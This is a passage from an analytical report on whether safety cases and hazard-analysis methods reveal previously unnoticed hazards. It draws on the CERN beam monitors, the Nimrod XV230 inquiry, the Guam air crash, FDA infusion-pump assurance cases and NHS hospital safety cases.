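Viger and colleagues did not compare their argument with any other method. In *A Discussion and Evaluation of the use of Eliminative Argumentation (EA)*, Rees proposes using the public CERN case to evaluate different risk assessment methods.

For now, the 2011 audit offers a rough contrast. The auditors came from the same firm but drew no argument diagram. They read documents and code, spent four days with the developers, and produced 16 findings and 12 recommendations. Without using defeaters, they found that the monitors depended on other systems for data on the beam's energy. They also found that one wrong keystroke in a database could raise the alarm thresholds for several detectors at once. They said they knew of no safeguard against this, though a 2008 review had already suggested one.

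The audit led CERN to plan some improvements. Zamantzas (2011), in *Summary*, lists better documentation, a complete plan for verifying the system and a continuous check of the high voltage, along with several changes unrelated to the recommendations. The list has no safeguard against mistyped thresholds, a hazard that reviewers had by then raised twice.

The comparison can't show that audits are better. The auditors saw the system at an earlier stage and had its code, whereas the later team worked mostly from published papers. CERN had also told the auditors not to look for additional hazards, but to concentrate on failures to request a dump and false requests. Even so, the audit shows that experienced reviewers can raise useful doubts about this system without a special notation.

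Other industrial reports on eliminative argumentation are less detailed. In 2020, Diemert and Joyce, who also co-authored the CERN study, reported on seven arguments they had built for industry: four for cars, two for railways and one for an industrial control system. The arguments ranged from 14 to 513 nodes. According to a summary by Viger and colleagues, the method increased confidence in the arguments and helped independent assessors, but the lessons were informal and the full arguments are not public. Increased confidence is also weak evidence that the method found missing hazards.

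BlackBerry QNX got more results from its effort, perhaps because its safety engineers could question the programmers directly, as Hobbs describes. The CERN team worked mainly from what engineers had already published, which is unlikely to include their private worries.

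## Accident inquiries and safety case reviews in aviation

On 2 September 2006, the Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 servicemen on board died. Engineers had completed a safety case for the Nimrod fleet the year before. Investigators knew which hazard had killed the crew and could look for it in the safety case, whereas at CERN nobody knew whether the argument had missed a serious hazard.

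The government appointed Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, to examine the wider causes. It published his report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), three years after the crash. He calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in the executive summary, which appears in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*.

### A fire hazard in the Nimrod's log

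The fire needed fuel and something hot enough to ignite it. A duct carrying hot air ran through a compartment beside one of the Nimrod's fuel tanks, and Haddon-Cave had no doubt that this duct ignited the fuel. He was less certain where the fuel came from, and ranked three possibilities. As a fault tree, his findings look like this:

```
Fire in the compartment beside the fuel tank
└─ AND
   ├─ Fuel collects in the compartment
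   │  └─ OR
   │     ├─ Overflow during air-to-air refuelling (most likely)
   │     ├─ Leak from a fuel coupling
   │     └─ Hot-air duct fails and damages a coupling (least likely)
   └─ Fuel touches the hot-air duct
```

Manufacturers had created the danger in stages. Hawker Siddeley fitted the duct in about 1969, and British Aerospace connected an air-conditioning pack to it in about 1979 and installed permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. To spot the danger, an engineer working on the refuelling equipment would have had to consider a duct that another company had fitted about twenty years earlier. Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in *Zen and Safety Cases* that the crew had no chance of controlling the fire because it started in an area they could not reach, with no automatic fire suppression.

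British military regulations began to require safety cases in September 2002. BAE Systems had started the Nimrod's safety case the year before and completed the first two phases. A Ministry of Defence project team did the third, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* puts the cost at £400,000. The safety case was retrospective, so the teams were looking for hazards in an aircraft that had already flown for three decades.

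BAE Systems listed the fire hazard from the hot-air duct as H73 but did not assess it properly, and left the entry both "Open" and "Unclassified". When the company handed over its work in 2004, 40% of the hazards in the log were still open and 30% were unclassified, with H73 counted in both groups. The ministry's team then rated H73 "Tolerable", and the Nimrods stayed in service.

Haddon-Cave writes that the safety case "missed the key dangers". He used similar words in a speech to the oil industry, which the Judiciary of England and Wales published as *Piper 25*. But the log shows that the authors had listed the duct hazard and then misjudged it, because nobody assessed it competently. On the hospital ward, the closest comparison is an omitted allergy for which the team never ran its trial, not the stopped blood thinner that nobody listed.

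The engineers may have missed part of the danger. Haddon-Cave names the refuelling equipment, alongside the duct, as a fire risk that a proper safety case would have identified, but his summary gives no log entry for the refuelling equipment. He also needed new evidence to conclude that an overflow was the most likely source of the fuel. If the engineers overlooked the possibility of an overflow, they missed a failure mode. But they could have recognised the danger without considering an overflow, because a leaking coupling would put fuel in the same compartment.

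Although the hazard was already in the log, Air Commodore George Baber, who had led the ministry's team, may not have understood how serious it was. He told the inquest that the team would not have passed the Nimrod as safe to fly if they had known then what they knew by the time of the inquest, according to a BBC report reposted in the forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*.

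### Why the Nimrod's reviewers did not notice

QinetiQ signed off BAE Systems' work without reading any of its reports, and sent someone inadequately briefed to the critical handover meeting. The ministry's team had put a relatively junior person in charge of the project and did not read the reports carefully. According to Haddon-Cave, BAE Systems deliberately hid from its customer how many hazards it had left open. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), the company apologised and accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own procedures.

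Hawkins and others recommend independent review to catch what a safety case's authors overlook. The Nimrod safety case formally had an independent adviser, but the adviser did not read the material it was supposed to review. Counting the open entries in the hazard log would have revealed the problem and required no knowledge of fuel systems.

Most of the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. This is very close to the confirmation bias that Leveson describes, but they would have brought that belief to any kind of safety review. None of the criticisms in Haddon-Cave's summary concerns the notation of the argument. Someone might have noticed in a GSN diagram that H73 had no evidence beneath it, but only if they had opened the document.

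In the chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, Haddon-Cave also describes years of reorganisation at the ministry while its logistics branch tried to cut costs by 20%. In 1998 a team reviewing the Nimrod's airworthiness had warned of low staffing and declining experience, and officials dismissed the warning as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". Ten years later, Haddon-Cave heard many of the same concerns from junior staff at the Nimrod's base. The ministry had also failed to involve operators properly in BAE Systems' part of the safety case.

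In November 2004, while the ministry's team was still working on the safety case, part of the hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave writes that this should have been a "wake up call". The rupture was direct evidence about the duct in log entry H73, and a team that treated its log as a list of open questions would have gone back to that entry.

Haddon-Cave believes that a careful safety case would have led engineers to identify and deal with the fire risks, preventing the crash. That is plausible for a hazard already on the list, though he made this judgment knowing which of the many entries had turned out to matter. He also uses "safety case" to mean the whole process of identifying, assessing and reducing hazards. In that sense, a better result would have come mostly from the hazard analysis, with the written argument recording that analysis.

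### "Risk cases"

Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* recounts that Haddon-Cave found the existing safety case system encouraged "paper safety" at the expense of real safety and did not give value for money. He wanted the military to keep safety cases but write them in-house, call them "Risk Cases", and make them more focused, proportionate and relevant.

The name "risk case" might make authors more willing to look for problems, much as BlackBerry QNX's engineers learned more when they asked programmers for occasions when a process had failed. Writing the case in-house could involve more people who know the aircraft. Both changes are sensible responses to what went wrong on the Nimrod, but Haddon-Cave had no trial showing that they would help anyone find an unlisted hazard. A risk case that left 40% of the hazards open would be no better than the Nimrod's safety case.

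The British military still uses safety cases and still calls them that. Its aviation regulator, the MAA, now has a manual on "Air System Safety Cases" and has commissioned research into how effective they are. Haddon-Cave's Nimrod review has also influenced other industries. For example, the British nuclear regulator, ONR, gives its inspectors an appendix on the shortcomings and traps he identified.

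### Fallacies in three safety cases

Researchers can also review safety cases without waiting for an accident. Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, collected eight public safety arguments and chose three that people without specialist knowledge could follow. The first supported a plan to let aircraft over Europe fly with less vertical distance between them. The second was for a proposed radioactive waste store in Switzerland's Opalinus Clay, and the third was a preliminary study of a single safety case for all European airspace.

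Two of the researchers read each argument separately and marked any reasoning that seemed faulty. They then compared notes and agreed on a final list:

| Safety case | Part they read | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Agreed total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical separation | Nine pages of GSN | 15 | 18 | 29 |
| Opalinus Clay | 22 pages of bulleted text | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Whole airspace | Two pages, mainly GSN | 10 | 8 | 14 |

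Most of the fallacies in the vertical separation case were reasons that did not support the claim above them. For example, the authors claimed to have enough direct evidence that the design of the flight crews' training was valid. Three of their four reasons were only that someone had specified parts of the training. Only the fourth was relevant to whether the design was any good. A reviewer who notices this has found weak evidence about a known subject, and the right response might be a better study of the training.

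The whole airspace case contained an omission closer to a missing hazard. One version of the argument divided the airspace into regions and claimed that the whole was safe because each region was, and the other was based on common rules. Neither covered what happens between regions, such as when one controller hands an aircraft over to another. Both reviewers caught this by examining the form of the argument. When a conclusion about a whole system rests only on claims about its parts, a reader should ask how the parts affect one another.

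Air traffic controllers hand over aircraft every day, however, so they surely knew of the danger. Greenwell and colleagues did not ask them, and write that they were judging the arguments, not the safety of the systems. At most, they found a hazard that the documents had left out. The safety study was also preliminary, so a later version might have covered handovers without any prompting.

Greenwell and colleagues used their findings to compile a list of 33 fallacies for reviewers. The sample entry is for "arguing from ignorance", which means supporting a claim by citing a lack of evidence against it. Their example begins, "All of the credible hazards have been identified", and the only reason given is that there is no evidence of others. SCSC uses nearly the same statement to illustrate a GSN assumption. Greenwell and colleagues accept such a claim if the author cites a sufficiently exhaustive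 search. A reviewer using their list could therefore send the ward's team back to search again, but would find nothing in it about stopped drugs.

The Opalinus Clay safety case shows how difficult the search for missing hazards can be. It argues that the site will remain stable enough for at least the next ten million years, and it leaves the choice of scenarios to a panel of experts. Greenwell and colleagues suggest publishing some of the scenarios the panel rejected, with reasons. This would be useful in any hazard log, because later readers could reconsider a rejected hazard without having to think of it themselves. The safety case also assumes that people who disturb the store will have present-day technology or something moderately better. Greenwell and colleagues admit that it is hard to see how anyone could avoid this assumption, but future inventions could still make the analysis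 worthless.

Both reviewers found the Opalinus Clay case the most convincing of the three, even though it was the only one they read entirely as text. The cases covered different subjects and had different authors, so this does not show that prose is better than GSN. But using diagrams evidently did not keep irrelevant reasons out of the aviation cases.

In the vertical separation case, the two reviewers found 29 fallacies between them but agreed on only four. All four were irrelevant reasons, and nearly all the fallacies of that type were repeats of a single inference. Reviewer A stopped marking this inference after the first few times, while reviewer B marked every instance. Among the other types, A found ten fallacies and B found three, with none in common. As with the two teams listing hazards on the ward, so little overlap suggests that a third reviewer would have found more.

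Greenwell and colleagues planned trials in which students and professional engineers would look for fallacies, with a control group to show whether the list of fallacies helped. A decade later, *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues, 2016) still described reviews as manual work that needed expensive expertise, and proposed using software for some of the work.

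### The altitude warning at Guam

Greenwell and Knight also re-examined an accident to see what its investigation had missed. On 6 August 1997, Korean Air flight 801 crashed into a hill while approaching the airport at Guam, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. The captain had lost track of the plane's position and descended too early. A ground-based computer system should have warned air traffic controllers that the plane was too low, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had switched off nearly all of its coverage.

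The system monitored aircraft within 55 nautical miles of the Guam radar. It had produced so many false alarms that managers created a zone in which it would give none. The zone had a radius of 54 nautical miles, which left only a thin ring around the outside:

(55² − 54²) / 55² = 0.036

The system therefore still worked in less than 4% of its area, all of it far from the runway. Investigators simulated the flight without the zone and found that controllers would have received a warning 64 seconds before the crash, which the investigators considered long enough to alert the crew.

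In *What Should Aviation Safety Incidents Teach Us?*, Greenwell and Knight trace the zone to a deliberate change that managers prepared in 1993 as a temporary measure and put into operation in February 1995. An FAA inspector noted it that July as an "informational" item and made no recommendation. The zone remained in new software in 1996 and went unmentioned in another inspection in May 1997. As with H73 on the Nimrod, the hazard had been on record for years before people died.

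The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the crash, named the disabled warning system as a contributing factor but made no recommendations about it. The FAA still reviewed 192 such systems and found two with the wrong settings. Flight checks at 23 facilities found another zone without warnings, in South Carolina, that the agency had not known about. Greenwell and Knight thought that everyone had still missed two broader lessons. The first was that nobody should change the settings of safety software without analysing how the change affects the safety of the whole system. The second was that people make mistakes when they maintain software, just as they do when they operate it, so the maintenance process needs checks against those mistakes.

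Two other crashes gave good evidence that fixing individual warning systems wasn't enough. After a crash near Washington's Dulles airport in 1994, investigators found that the warning system there was using the wrong minimum altitude. The FAA promised a national review and reported in January 1996 that it was complete, but nothing had changed at Guam. In 1998, after the FAA's reforms following the Guam crash, a plane crashed at Houston. The warning system there was set to a minimum of 100 feet instead of 402, the same kind of error as at Dulles.

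The two lessons from the re-analysis had not appeared in the official investigation. However, Greenwell and Knight do not draw a structured safety argument for the warning system. They treat it as one of several barriers against flying into the ground, along with the landing instruments, the cockpit warning system and the other members of the crew. The risk is acceptably low only if these barriers do not tend to fail together.

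The details they give suggest that two of the barriers did share a weakness. Managers disabled the ground system because of its false alarms. The crew largely ignored the cockpit system's altitude calls, and Greenwell and Knight suggest this may have been because such systems were known for false alarms over Guam. Asking about independence uncovered the busy periods on the ward. It might also have uncovered the false alarms here, which have a practical remedy.

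Greenwell and colleagues later built such reviews into a procedure. After a failure, engineers would return to the safety case, which gives the reasons for believing the system is safe, and use the list of fallacies to find which reason was wrong. They would then repair the case and share the lesson with other projects. Engineers could well find a missing hazard by reviewing the written argument this way, but only after the system had failed.

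### Safety cases for unmanned aircraft

Unmanned aircraft should be a better test than the Nimrod of whether safety arguments find missing hazards, because engineers have less experience of what can go wrong with them. Much of the published work comes from NASA's Ames Research Center in California. In *Automating the Generation of Heterogeneous Aviation Safety Cases*, Denney, Pai and Pohl (2011) worked on software that produces parts of a safety case, using a small unmanned plane, the Swift, as their example. This could save a lot of work, but software that assembles an argument from existing analyses can include only the hazards in those analyses.

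Denney and Pai, in *Argument-Based Airworthiness Assurance of Small UAS*, present the safety argument as a way to communicate how an aircraft's design and flight restrictions together make it acceptably safe. They also want it to serve as a central record of the safety work. Both aims concern documenting hazards the team already knows about.

Another of their projects supported a NASA science mission over the Arctic. Pilots must normally watch for other aircraft and avoid them, but an unmanned plane has no pilot aboard to do this. *Assuring Ground-Based Detect and Avoid for UAS Operations*, by Denney, Pai and colleagues, describes how the mission used a radar on the ground instead. The safety work had to justify the radar as an alternative way to meet the usual requirement. It started from the hazard of a collision, and the new work was to show that the radar could control that hazard.

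In *Making a Risk Informed Safety Case* (2022), analysis again comes before argument. Denney and Pai used bow-tie diagrams to work out requirements for an unmanned rotorcraft. They later used the diagrams in a safety case for flights beyond the pilot's sight, which require regulatory approval. If someone thinks of a new cause while drawing the bow-tie, the finished argument will contain it, but it will have been found through the bow-tie analysis.

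### STPA against fault trees in aviation

STPA's developers claim that it finds accident causes that older methods miss. Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World* has a section comparing STPA with traditional techniques, and others on how controls weaken over time and how to analyse an organisation as part of a system.

The Guam crash shows why those topics could matter. An analyst using STPA might start by asking how a controller could fail to tell a low-flying crew to climb. One answer is that the controller receives no warning because managers have switched it off. An analyst drawing a fault tree might write "warning system fails" and assign it the small probability of a computer fault. But for the two and a half years before the crash, the probability that the system would miss a low-flying plane near the runway was close to 1, even though the computer was working as managers had set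 it up.

An analyst could also include the managers' decision in a fault tree. The example relies on hindsight, and after an accident, supporters of almost any method can show how it would have led analysts to the cause.

Published comparisons between STPA and official fault trees have further problems. STPA's developers have run many of them, and if their analysts have read the official tree, they start with all of its findings and can spend their time adding to them. STPA may also list more causes because the official analysts had a narrower task. Regulators often want to know whether an accident is rarer than some target, which encourages analysts to concentrate on parts with known failure rates.

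STPA also takes time to learn, and analysts can find it harder to identify particular hardware or software faults with it, so a comparison should count what each method missed. The comparison should give both teams equal time and have pilots, controllers and maintenance staff mark which findings were new to them.

### Why accident inquiries give a distorted sample

An inquiry like Haddon-Cave's examines a safety case because an aircraft has crashed. If a team preparing another safety case had found a similar fire hazard in time, the manufacturer would have moved the duct, no one would have died, and there would have been no inquiry.

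Readers can't tell from a single inquiry report how often safety cases reveal unnoticed hazards. Suppose that 100 aircraft fleets each have one fatal hazard that nobody has noticed. Analysts writing the safety cases find 90 of these hazards, and the manufacturers fix them. Two of the remaining ten cause crashes, and investigators find both times that the safety case missed the hazard. If the analysts instead found only ten hazards, a ninth as many, the other 90 would cause 18 crashes at the same rate, and investigators would reach the same finding in all 18 inquiries.

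The number of crashes differs, but it is hard to use as evidence. Accident rates also depend on better engines, training and weather forecasts, and nobody knows how many unnoticed hazards the aircraft had to begin with.

Positive reports have the opposite bias, because the people who develop a method usually choose which projects to write about, and a company has little reason to publish a safety case that found nothing. Greenwell and colleagues could read only public arguments, which may be tidier than the ones companies keep private.

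Non-fatal incidents would be a better source of evidence because they are far more common than crashes, and airlines and air forces already record many of them. For each one, an investigator could check whether the hazard log, as it stood the day before, had omitted the hazard, listed but misjudged it, or listed and properly assessed it. After the duct ruptured on the other Nimrod in November 2004, this check would have led investigators to entry H73 nearly two years before XV230 caught fire.

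## Safety case reviews of medical devices and hospital care

Infusion pumps deliver drugs or nutrients into a patient's body at a programmed rate. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether medical devices may go on sale, received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving these pumps from 2005 to 2009, before it asked anyone to write a safety argument for one. Occupational Health & Safety's *FDA Launches Initiative to Reduce Infusion Pump Risks* (2010) puts the deaths in those reports at more than 500, though a report doesn't prove that the pump was to blame. Manufacturers carried out 87 recalls in the same years, 14 of them in the most serious class, for devices with a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death.

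FDA's *White Paper* (2010) attributes many of the problems to poor design. One pump occasionally registered a single keystroke as two, a fault called "key bounce", so a nurse who typed one zero could enter two. Screens could also leave users unsure whether to enter a patient's weight in pounds or kilograms. The agency had dealt with failures case by case, but the same ones kept happening. In April 2010 it announced a broader initiative, which included assurance cases, a public workshop and an offer to check manufacturers' software code for errors.

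Some pump manufacturers could not explain certain failures and reported the cause as "unknown". Later analyses traced many of these failures to design problems that the manufacturers could have corrected during development. Pumps were therefore a good test of whether writing a safety argument reveals such problems before a patient is hurt.

### What a manufacturer had to argue

Infusion pumps reach the American market through the 510(k) procedure, in which a manufacturer shows that its device is as safe and effective as one already on sale. The FDA's final guidance, *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014), recommends that manufacturers present this information as a safety assurance case but does not legally require it.

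The top claim is that the pump is safe for its intended users and setting. To support this claim, the manufacturer argues that it has dealt with the causes of four broad hazards: delivering the drug wrongly, delivering the wrong drug, contamination, and injuries such as burns or electric shocks. It must also give evidence that each control works. The manufacturer can use any notation for the argument.

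According to FDA's *Safety Assurance Case* (2014), a statement to government officials who review paperwork requirements, manufacturers who modify a pump typically analyse the part they have changed. The agency hoped that an argument about the whole pump would also show the change's effects elsewhere, and that working through the argument systematically would make people less likely to overlook something.

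Suppose a manufacturer fits an infusion pump with a brighter screen that drains the battery faster. An engineer who analyses only the screen may not think about the low-battery alarm, but one who updates the whole safety argument will reach the claim that the alarm gives a nurse enough time to find a charger, and may notice that the test supporting it used the old screen. The argument would then have helped the engineer find a new cause of a known hazard, an infusion that stops without enough warning. A table linking each part to the tests that depend on it might have done the same.

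The agency also recommends a separate argument that the hazard analysis is complete, covering its techniques, procedures and results. It bases this recommendation on its "experience reviewing safety cases", which suggests that early submissions had not justified their hazard lists well enough. Writing such an argument could lead a team to search for hazards again or only to describe the search it had already made, as could the process argument Hawkins proposed for his insulin pump.

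FDA reviewers have one check that does not depend on which hazards the manufacturer thought of. They compare the safety argument with incident reports and other data from pumps already in use, and suggest that manufacturers do the same. If a reviewer finds a type of failure in those reports that the safety case omits, the hazard will be new to the documents and possibly to the manufacturer, but it will have been found through earlier incidents and an outside reader.

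### The regulator's own list of hazards

Manufacturers did not have to start with a blank page. The guidance has eight tables of example hazards with their potential causes, sorted by source, and tells manufacturers to add whatever is particular to their own pump. These are a few of the entries:

| Source | Hazard | Potential cause |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Uncontrolled flow of the drug | The pump is much higher than the infusion site |
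| Hardware | Incorrect dose entered | Protection against key bounce fails |
| Software | Failure to alarm | Someone has set the alarm thresholds wrongly |
| Chemical | Loss of drug potency | The drug sticks to the pump's materials |
| Use | User ignores warnings | Warnings appear too often |

The tables contain no claims, strategies or evidence, but an engineer could learn a lot from them. The first entry describes a problem that can occur even when nothing in the pump is broken. The last describes a weakness also seen in the false altitude alarms at Guam.

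In 2010, for example, the agency described key bounce as a fault in a real pump, and four years later it appeared in a table that every manufacturer could read. An engineer who had never heard of it would learn of it from the table before writing any argument. The finished safety case would include key bounce, but whoever investigated the faulty pump would have found the hazard, and the regulator would have passed it on.

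The agency was also working with outside researchers on the Generic Infusion Pump project, which produced a software safety model and reference specifications for manufacturers to adapt. Analysing a generic pump saves each company from rediscovering the hazards that all pumps share. Manufacturers still have to do their own analysis because the generic one can't cover the peculiarities of each product.

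The length of a hazard list is a poor measure of how much it covers. A commenter on the agency's paperwork estimate counted 56 hazards in the draft guidance. Many entries in the final tables, such as "battery failure" and "memory failure", are what Leveson and Thomas would call causes, and most of them lead to one of four broad hazards.

That commenter estimated that an experienced team would need 560 hours to write an assurance case, at ten hours per hazard. Another commenter informally surveyed manufacturers and found that a case took an average of almost 13 months of one person's work, with a maximum of 36. The agency kept its estimate of 112 hours. It replied that, in its experience, much of the effort went into "correct and complete identification of hazards" and ways of controlling them, work that other rules already required.

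The agency was defending a figure on a form, but its reply also distinguishes the hazard analysis from the assurance case. The hazard analysis was required either way, so any hazards it revealed would have been found without the assurance case. The argument's contribution could come only from the additional work, which the agency estimated at 112 hours.

### What came of the first submissions

In August 2010, four months after the draft guidance, The Gray Sheet's *Early Infusion Pump "Assurance" Cases Inadequate, CDRH Branch Chief Says* (2010) reported the agency's view that manufacturers' first attempts at safety cases had not been particularly successful. Richard Chapman, who led the branch that reviews pumps, also said that preparing the cases was slowing submissions, according to The Gray Sheet's *Assurance Cases Are Slowing Down Infusion Pump Submissions, Branch Chief Says*. Most manufacturers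 had probably never written a safety case before, so these early problems are weak evidence against the method.

The agency then ran a pilot with 30 submissions received between April 2010 and August 2012. FDA's *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* reports that manufacturers took longer to answer FDA's questions, but FDA cleared more pumps and manufacturers withdrew fewer submissions. FDA's own review time did not change significantly.

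These results could mean that the pumps improved, or only that their documentation did. A manufacturer is less likely to withdraw if a reviewer can see which test supports which claim. Engineers may have used the extra days to answer a question with new laboratory work that revealed a fault, or just to redraw a diagram. The agency did not publish the size of these effects or the number of hazards discovered during the pilot.

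Later publications did not fill the gap either. The agency said in 2014 that it did not intend to publish or tabulate the information it collected through assurance cases, and it treats the submissions as confidential. *The Role of Evidence in the Review of Infusion Pumps* (Chapman, 2015), a set of slides for a conference on software certification, explains what evidence a manufacturer should supply, mostly by quoting the guidance, and gives no examples of hazards found by a review. The agency also helped a standards body, the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation, develop technical reports on assurance cases. Those reports could help manufacturers write better arguments, but such advice is not evidence that assurance cases uncover missing hazards.

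Recall figures from before and after 2010 would be hard to interpret even if someone had compiled them, because the agency inspected all 20 registered pump manufacturers starting in November 2011. It reports that inspection findings improved and that companies started corrective actions as a result. Fewer incidents might therefore be due to the inspections, and more recalls might mean that inspectors were finding faults that companies had missed.

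A better test would be to look up each recalled pump's fault in its assurance case, much as investigators could look up aviation incidents in a hazard log. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2019) have already done part of this work in *A Hazard Analysis of Class I Recalls of Infusion Pumps*, which aimed to classify device hazards and apply the classification to adverse event data on pumps. The assurance cases are in the agency's confidential files, so only the agency, or researchers it trusts, could make the comparison.

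### What hospitals might borrow

Hospitals have also considered writing safety cases for the care they give, such as the handover of patients from day staff to night staff. Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016), in *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*, looked for lessons in the car, civil aviation, defence, nuclear power, petrochemical and railway industries. Experts on each industry reviewed its literature in early 2011, two others checked each review, and workshop participants discussed the results.

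The reviewers found that industries had adopted safety cases because the idea seemed sensible, without anyone having shown that it worked. Safety on Britain's railways kept improving after safety cases were introduced in 1994, but privatisation was reorganising the industry at the same time. Aircraft certification generally does without safety cases, and aircraft have an extremely low accident rate. In the petrochemical industry, the reviewers found little published evidence of improvement but thought it hard to deny that reviewing hazards and assessing risks is beneficial. That is a fair defence of hazard analysis, whether or not anyone then writes a safety argument.

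The petrochemical review also warns that a company may hire consultants to write a standard report, with little involvement from the people who run the plant. This matters especially for finding missing hazards, because Habli and colleagues suggest that safety cases may work by prompting engineers to understand their own system better. If they are right, a company that buys a finished report gets the least helpful part of a safety case.

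Sujan and colleagues recommend that hospitals, at least at first, use safety cases to describe their risks openly rather than to prove to a regulator that care is acceptably safe. British industries judge acceptability by whether risks are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), meaning that an operator must reduce a risk unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Hospitals have no comparable standard. They would also need regulators to promise not to hold an honest account of their risks against them. Sujan likewise concluded in an earlier paper, *The development of safety cases for healthcare services* (2015), that safety cases could encourage hospitals to look for risks in advance but might need adapting.

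### Nine hospitals look at their own risks

Teams at nine National Health Service hospital sites, at least one in Scotland, wrote safety cases in a programme called Safer Clinical Systems. Eight sites took part from 2011 to 2014, and five of them continued until 2016 along with one new site. Each team chose a route that patients take through the hospital and a problem to reduce, such as prescribing errors in an acute medical unit or slow recognition of sepsis. The team mapped the route, searched it for hazards with structured tools and introduced changes. It then wrote its safety case, mainly for the hospital's own executives and board.

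*What can Safety Cases offer for patient safety?* (Liberati, Martin and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the programme. The evaluation drew on 128 interviews with team members and programme leaders, 15 interviews with senior hospital leaders, more than 850 hours of observation, and the 13 safety cases that the teams submitted. One site struggled with the programme and never produced its safety case. The Health Foundation, a charity, paid for both the programme and the evaluation.

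The safety cases varied a great deal, and not all of them reported every figure:

| | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Pages, without summary and appendices | 20 | 14–40 |
| Hazards or failure modes | 22 | 5–99 |
| Hazards rated high-risk | 7.5 | 4–36 |
| Changes chosen to control the risks | 7 | 2–40 |

The hazard counts are a poor guide to which service was most dangerous, because they include failure modes and the teams studied different services.

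In the interviews, one participant said that after years in the hospital "there's still things you didn't realise actually went on", and called this an eye-opener. Liberati and colleagues conclude that the work revealed some previously hidden hazards. This is closer than anything in the CERN study to finding a hazard that the people running the system didn't know about.

But the same participant explained that the project team learned this by talking to the staff. On the imaginary ward, a project team would find out the same way that night staff print the summaries before the records system goes down. Learning this is very useful to the project team, who can write it into a document and take it to the board, but the staff already knew it.

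Both the participants and the researchers credit mapping the patient's route and assessing its risks with structured tools. The arguments were the weakest part of the safety cases. Each safety case was supposed to make a claim about how safe the service now was and support it with a "confidence argument". No team made an unambiguous claim with strong support, and some listed their project's activities instead. None explicitly discussed whether its risks were as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

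So teams found hazards even though they wrote poor arguments or hardly any. This is good evidence that a structured argument isn't necessary for discovery in a hospital. Teams might still have found more with a well-made argument, but none produced one. Perhaps knowing they would have to write a safety case made people map more carefully, and a comparison with teams that only drew the map would help to settle that.

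### Problems that stayed off the page

Some teams were frank about their risks. One reported 99 ways its service could fail, said that reliability was still unacceptably low and called for a radical redesign. Another told its hospital's board that its processes were unsafe. Others were more guarded about the risks that remained after their changes.

Staff also left out some things they knew. At one meeting, they discussed changes that they thought would be good but knew they could not make, and according to the observer's notes "they didn't even bother to write them down". A board member who reads the resulting safety case sees only part of what the staff know. Anyone who later compares it with a fresh analysis might count an old complaint as a new discovery.

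Several teams hoped that a safety case would win them attention and money from senior managers. This gave them good reason to look for hazards and describe them vividly, though they might exaggerate, which is the opposite of the incentive Leveson worries about.

### What managers did with the results

Some senior leaders welcomed the safety cases and said that an unsafe service would always take priority. Others could not see how they differed from the risk registers that hospitals already kept, which also list risks and what the hospital is doing about them. The systematic look at a patient's whole route seems to have been new, but a hospital could do that and record the results in its existing register.

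Teams could fix some of the problems they found, such as poor communication or confusion about who was responsible for a task, and most sites designed or introduced some controls. They could not fix larger problems, including staffing levels, computer systems that could not exchange data, and delays in discharging patients. For these, they often relied on training and written procedures. Managers could not always do more, because some of these problems depended on other organisations or national funding.

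Hospitals also had to weigh predicted harm against harm that had already happened. One leader compared them to councils that wait for a death before they pay for a road crossing. Another feared that a hospital would perfect one service because it had a safety case, "while everything else is actually terrible". The second concern is reasonable when a hospital has hundreds of services and has studied only one. But it applies to any close study of part of a hospital, and waiting for injuries is hardly a better way to set priorities. Some leaders also worried about how the press would react to a candid document.

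The hospitals changed, but it is unclear whether patients became safer. Statistical analysis did not always support the improvements some teams claimed, and Liberati and colleagues say problems with the data limited their ability to measure the effect.

### Writing for a regulator or for oneself

A pump manufacturer submits its safety case to an agency that can keep the pump off the market. An unresolved hazard could delay sales, so the manufacturer has a commercial reason to show every hazard as controlled and little reason to disclose hazards it is unsure about. The hospital teams, by contrast, could write that their service was unsafe and still keep it running.

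The regulator's power also has an advantage, because when FDA reviewers ask about a gap, the manufacturer must answer or go without clearance. Hospital boards could read about a hazard and do nothing, and Liberati and colleagues suggest that leaders may have felt less pressure to act because no regulator was involved. If so, an outside authority makes people more likely to fix a documented hazard, but may make them less willing to document it.

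This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The pump submissions are confidential, so outsiders cannot judge how candid the manufacturers were, and a pump is much simpler to analyse than a hospital service. People can also conceal problems from a customer, as BAE Systems did with the Nimrod's open hazards, according to Haddon-Cave.

Hospital software belongs to both settings. *Changing the patient safety mindset* (Sujan and Habli, 2023) notes that manufacturers of health information technology for the NHS in England have had to submit clinical safety cases since 2013, but with a narrow focus on the technology. The supplier of the ward's summariser could thoroughly test how the model handles typed notes and scanned letters, but it could not know about the printed summaries unless somebody at the hospital asked the night staff and was willing to pass on the answer.

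## Surveys, interviews and reviews of the literature

Most companies keep their safety cases private, so researchers usually have to ask practitioners what safety cases achieve. In two sets of interviews, engineers and assessors mostly valued safety cases for communication and for showing that a company had followed the relevant standards. A few said that writing one made them notice gaps in their reasoning, but neither study gives an example of a hazard found this way.

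### What developers and assessors value

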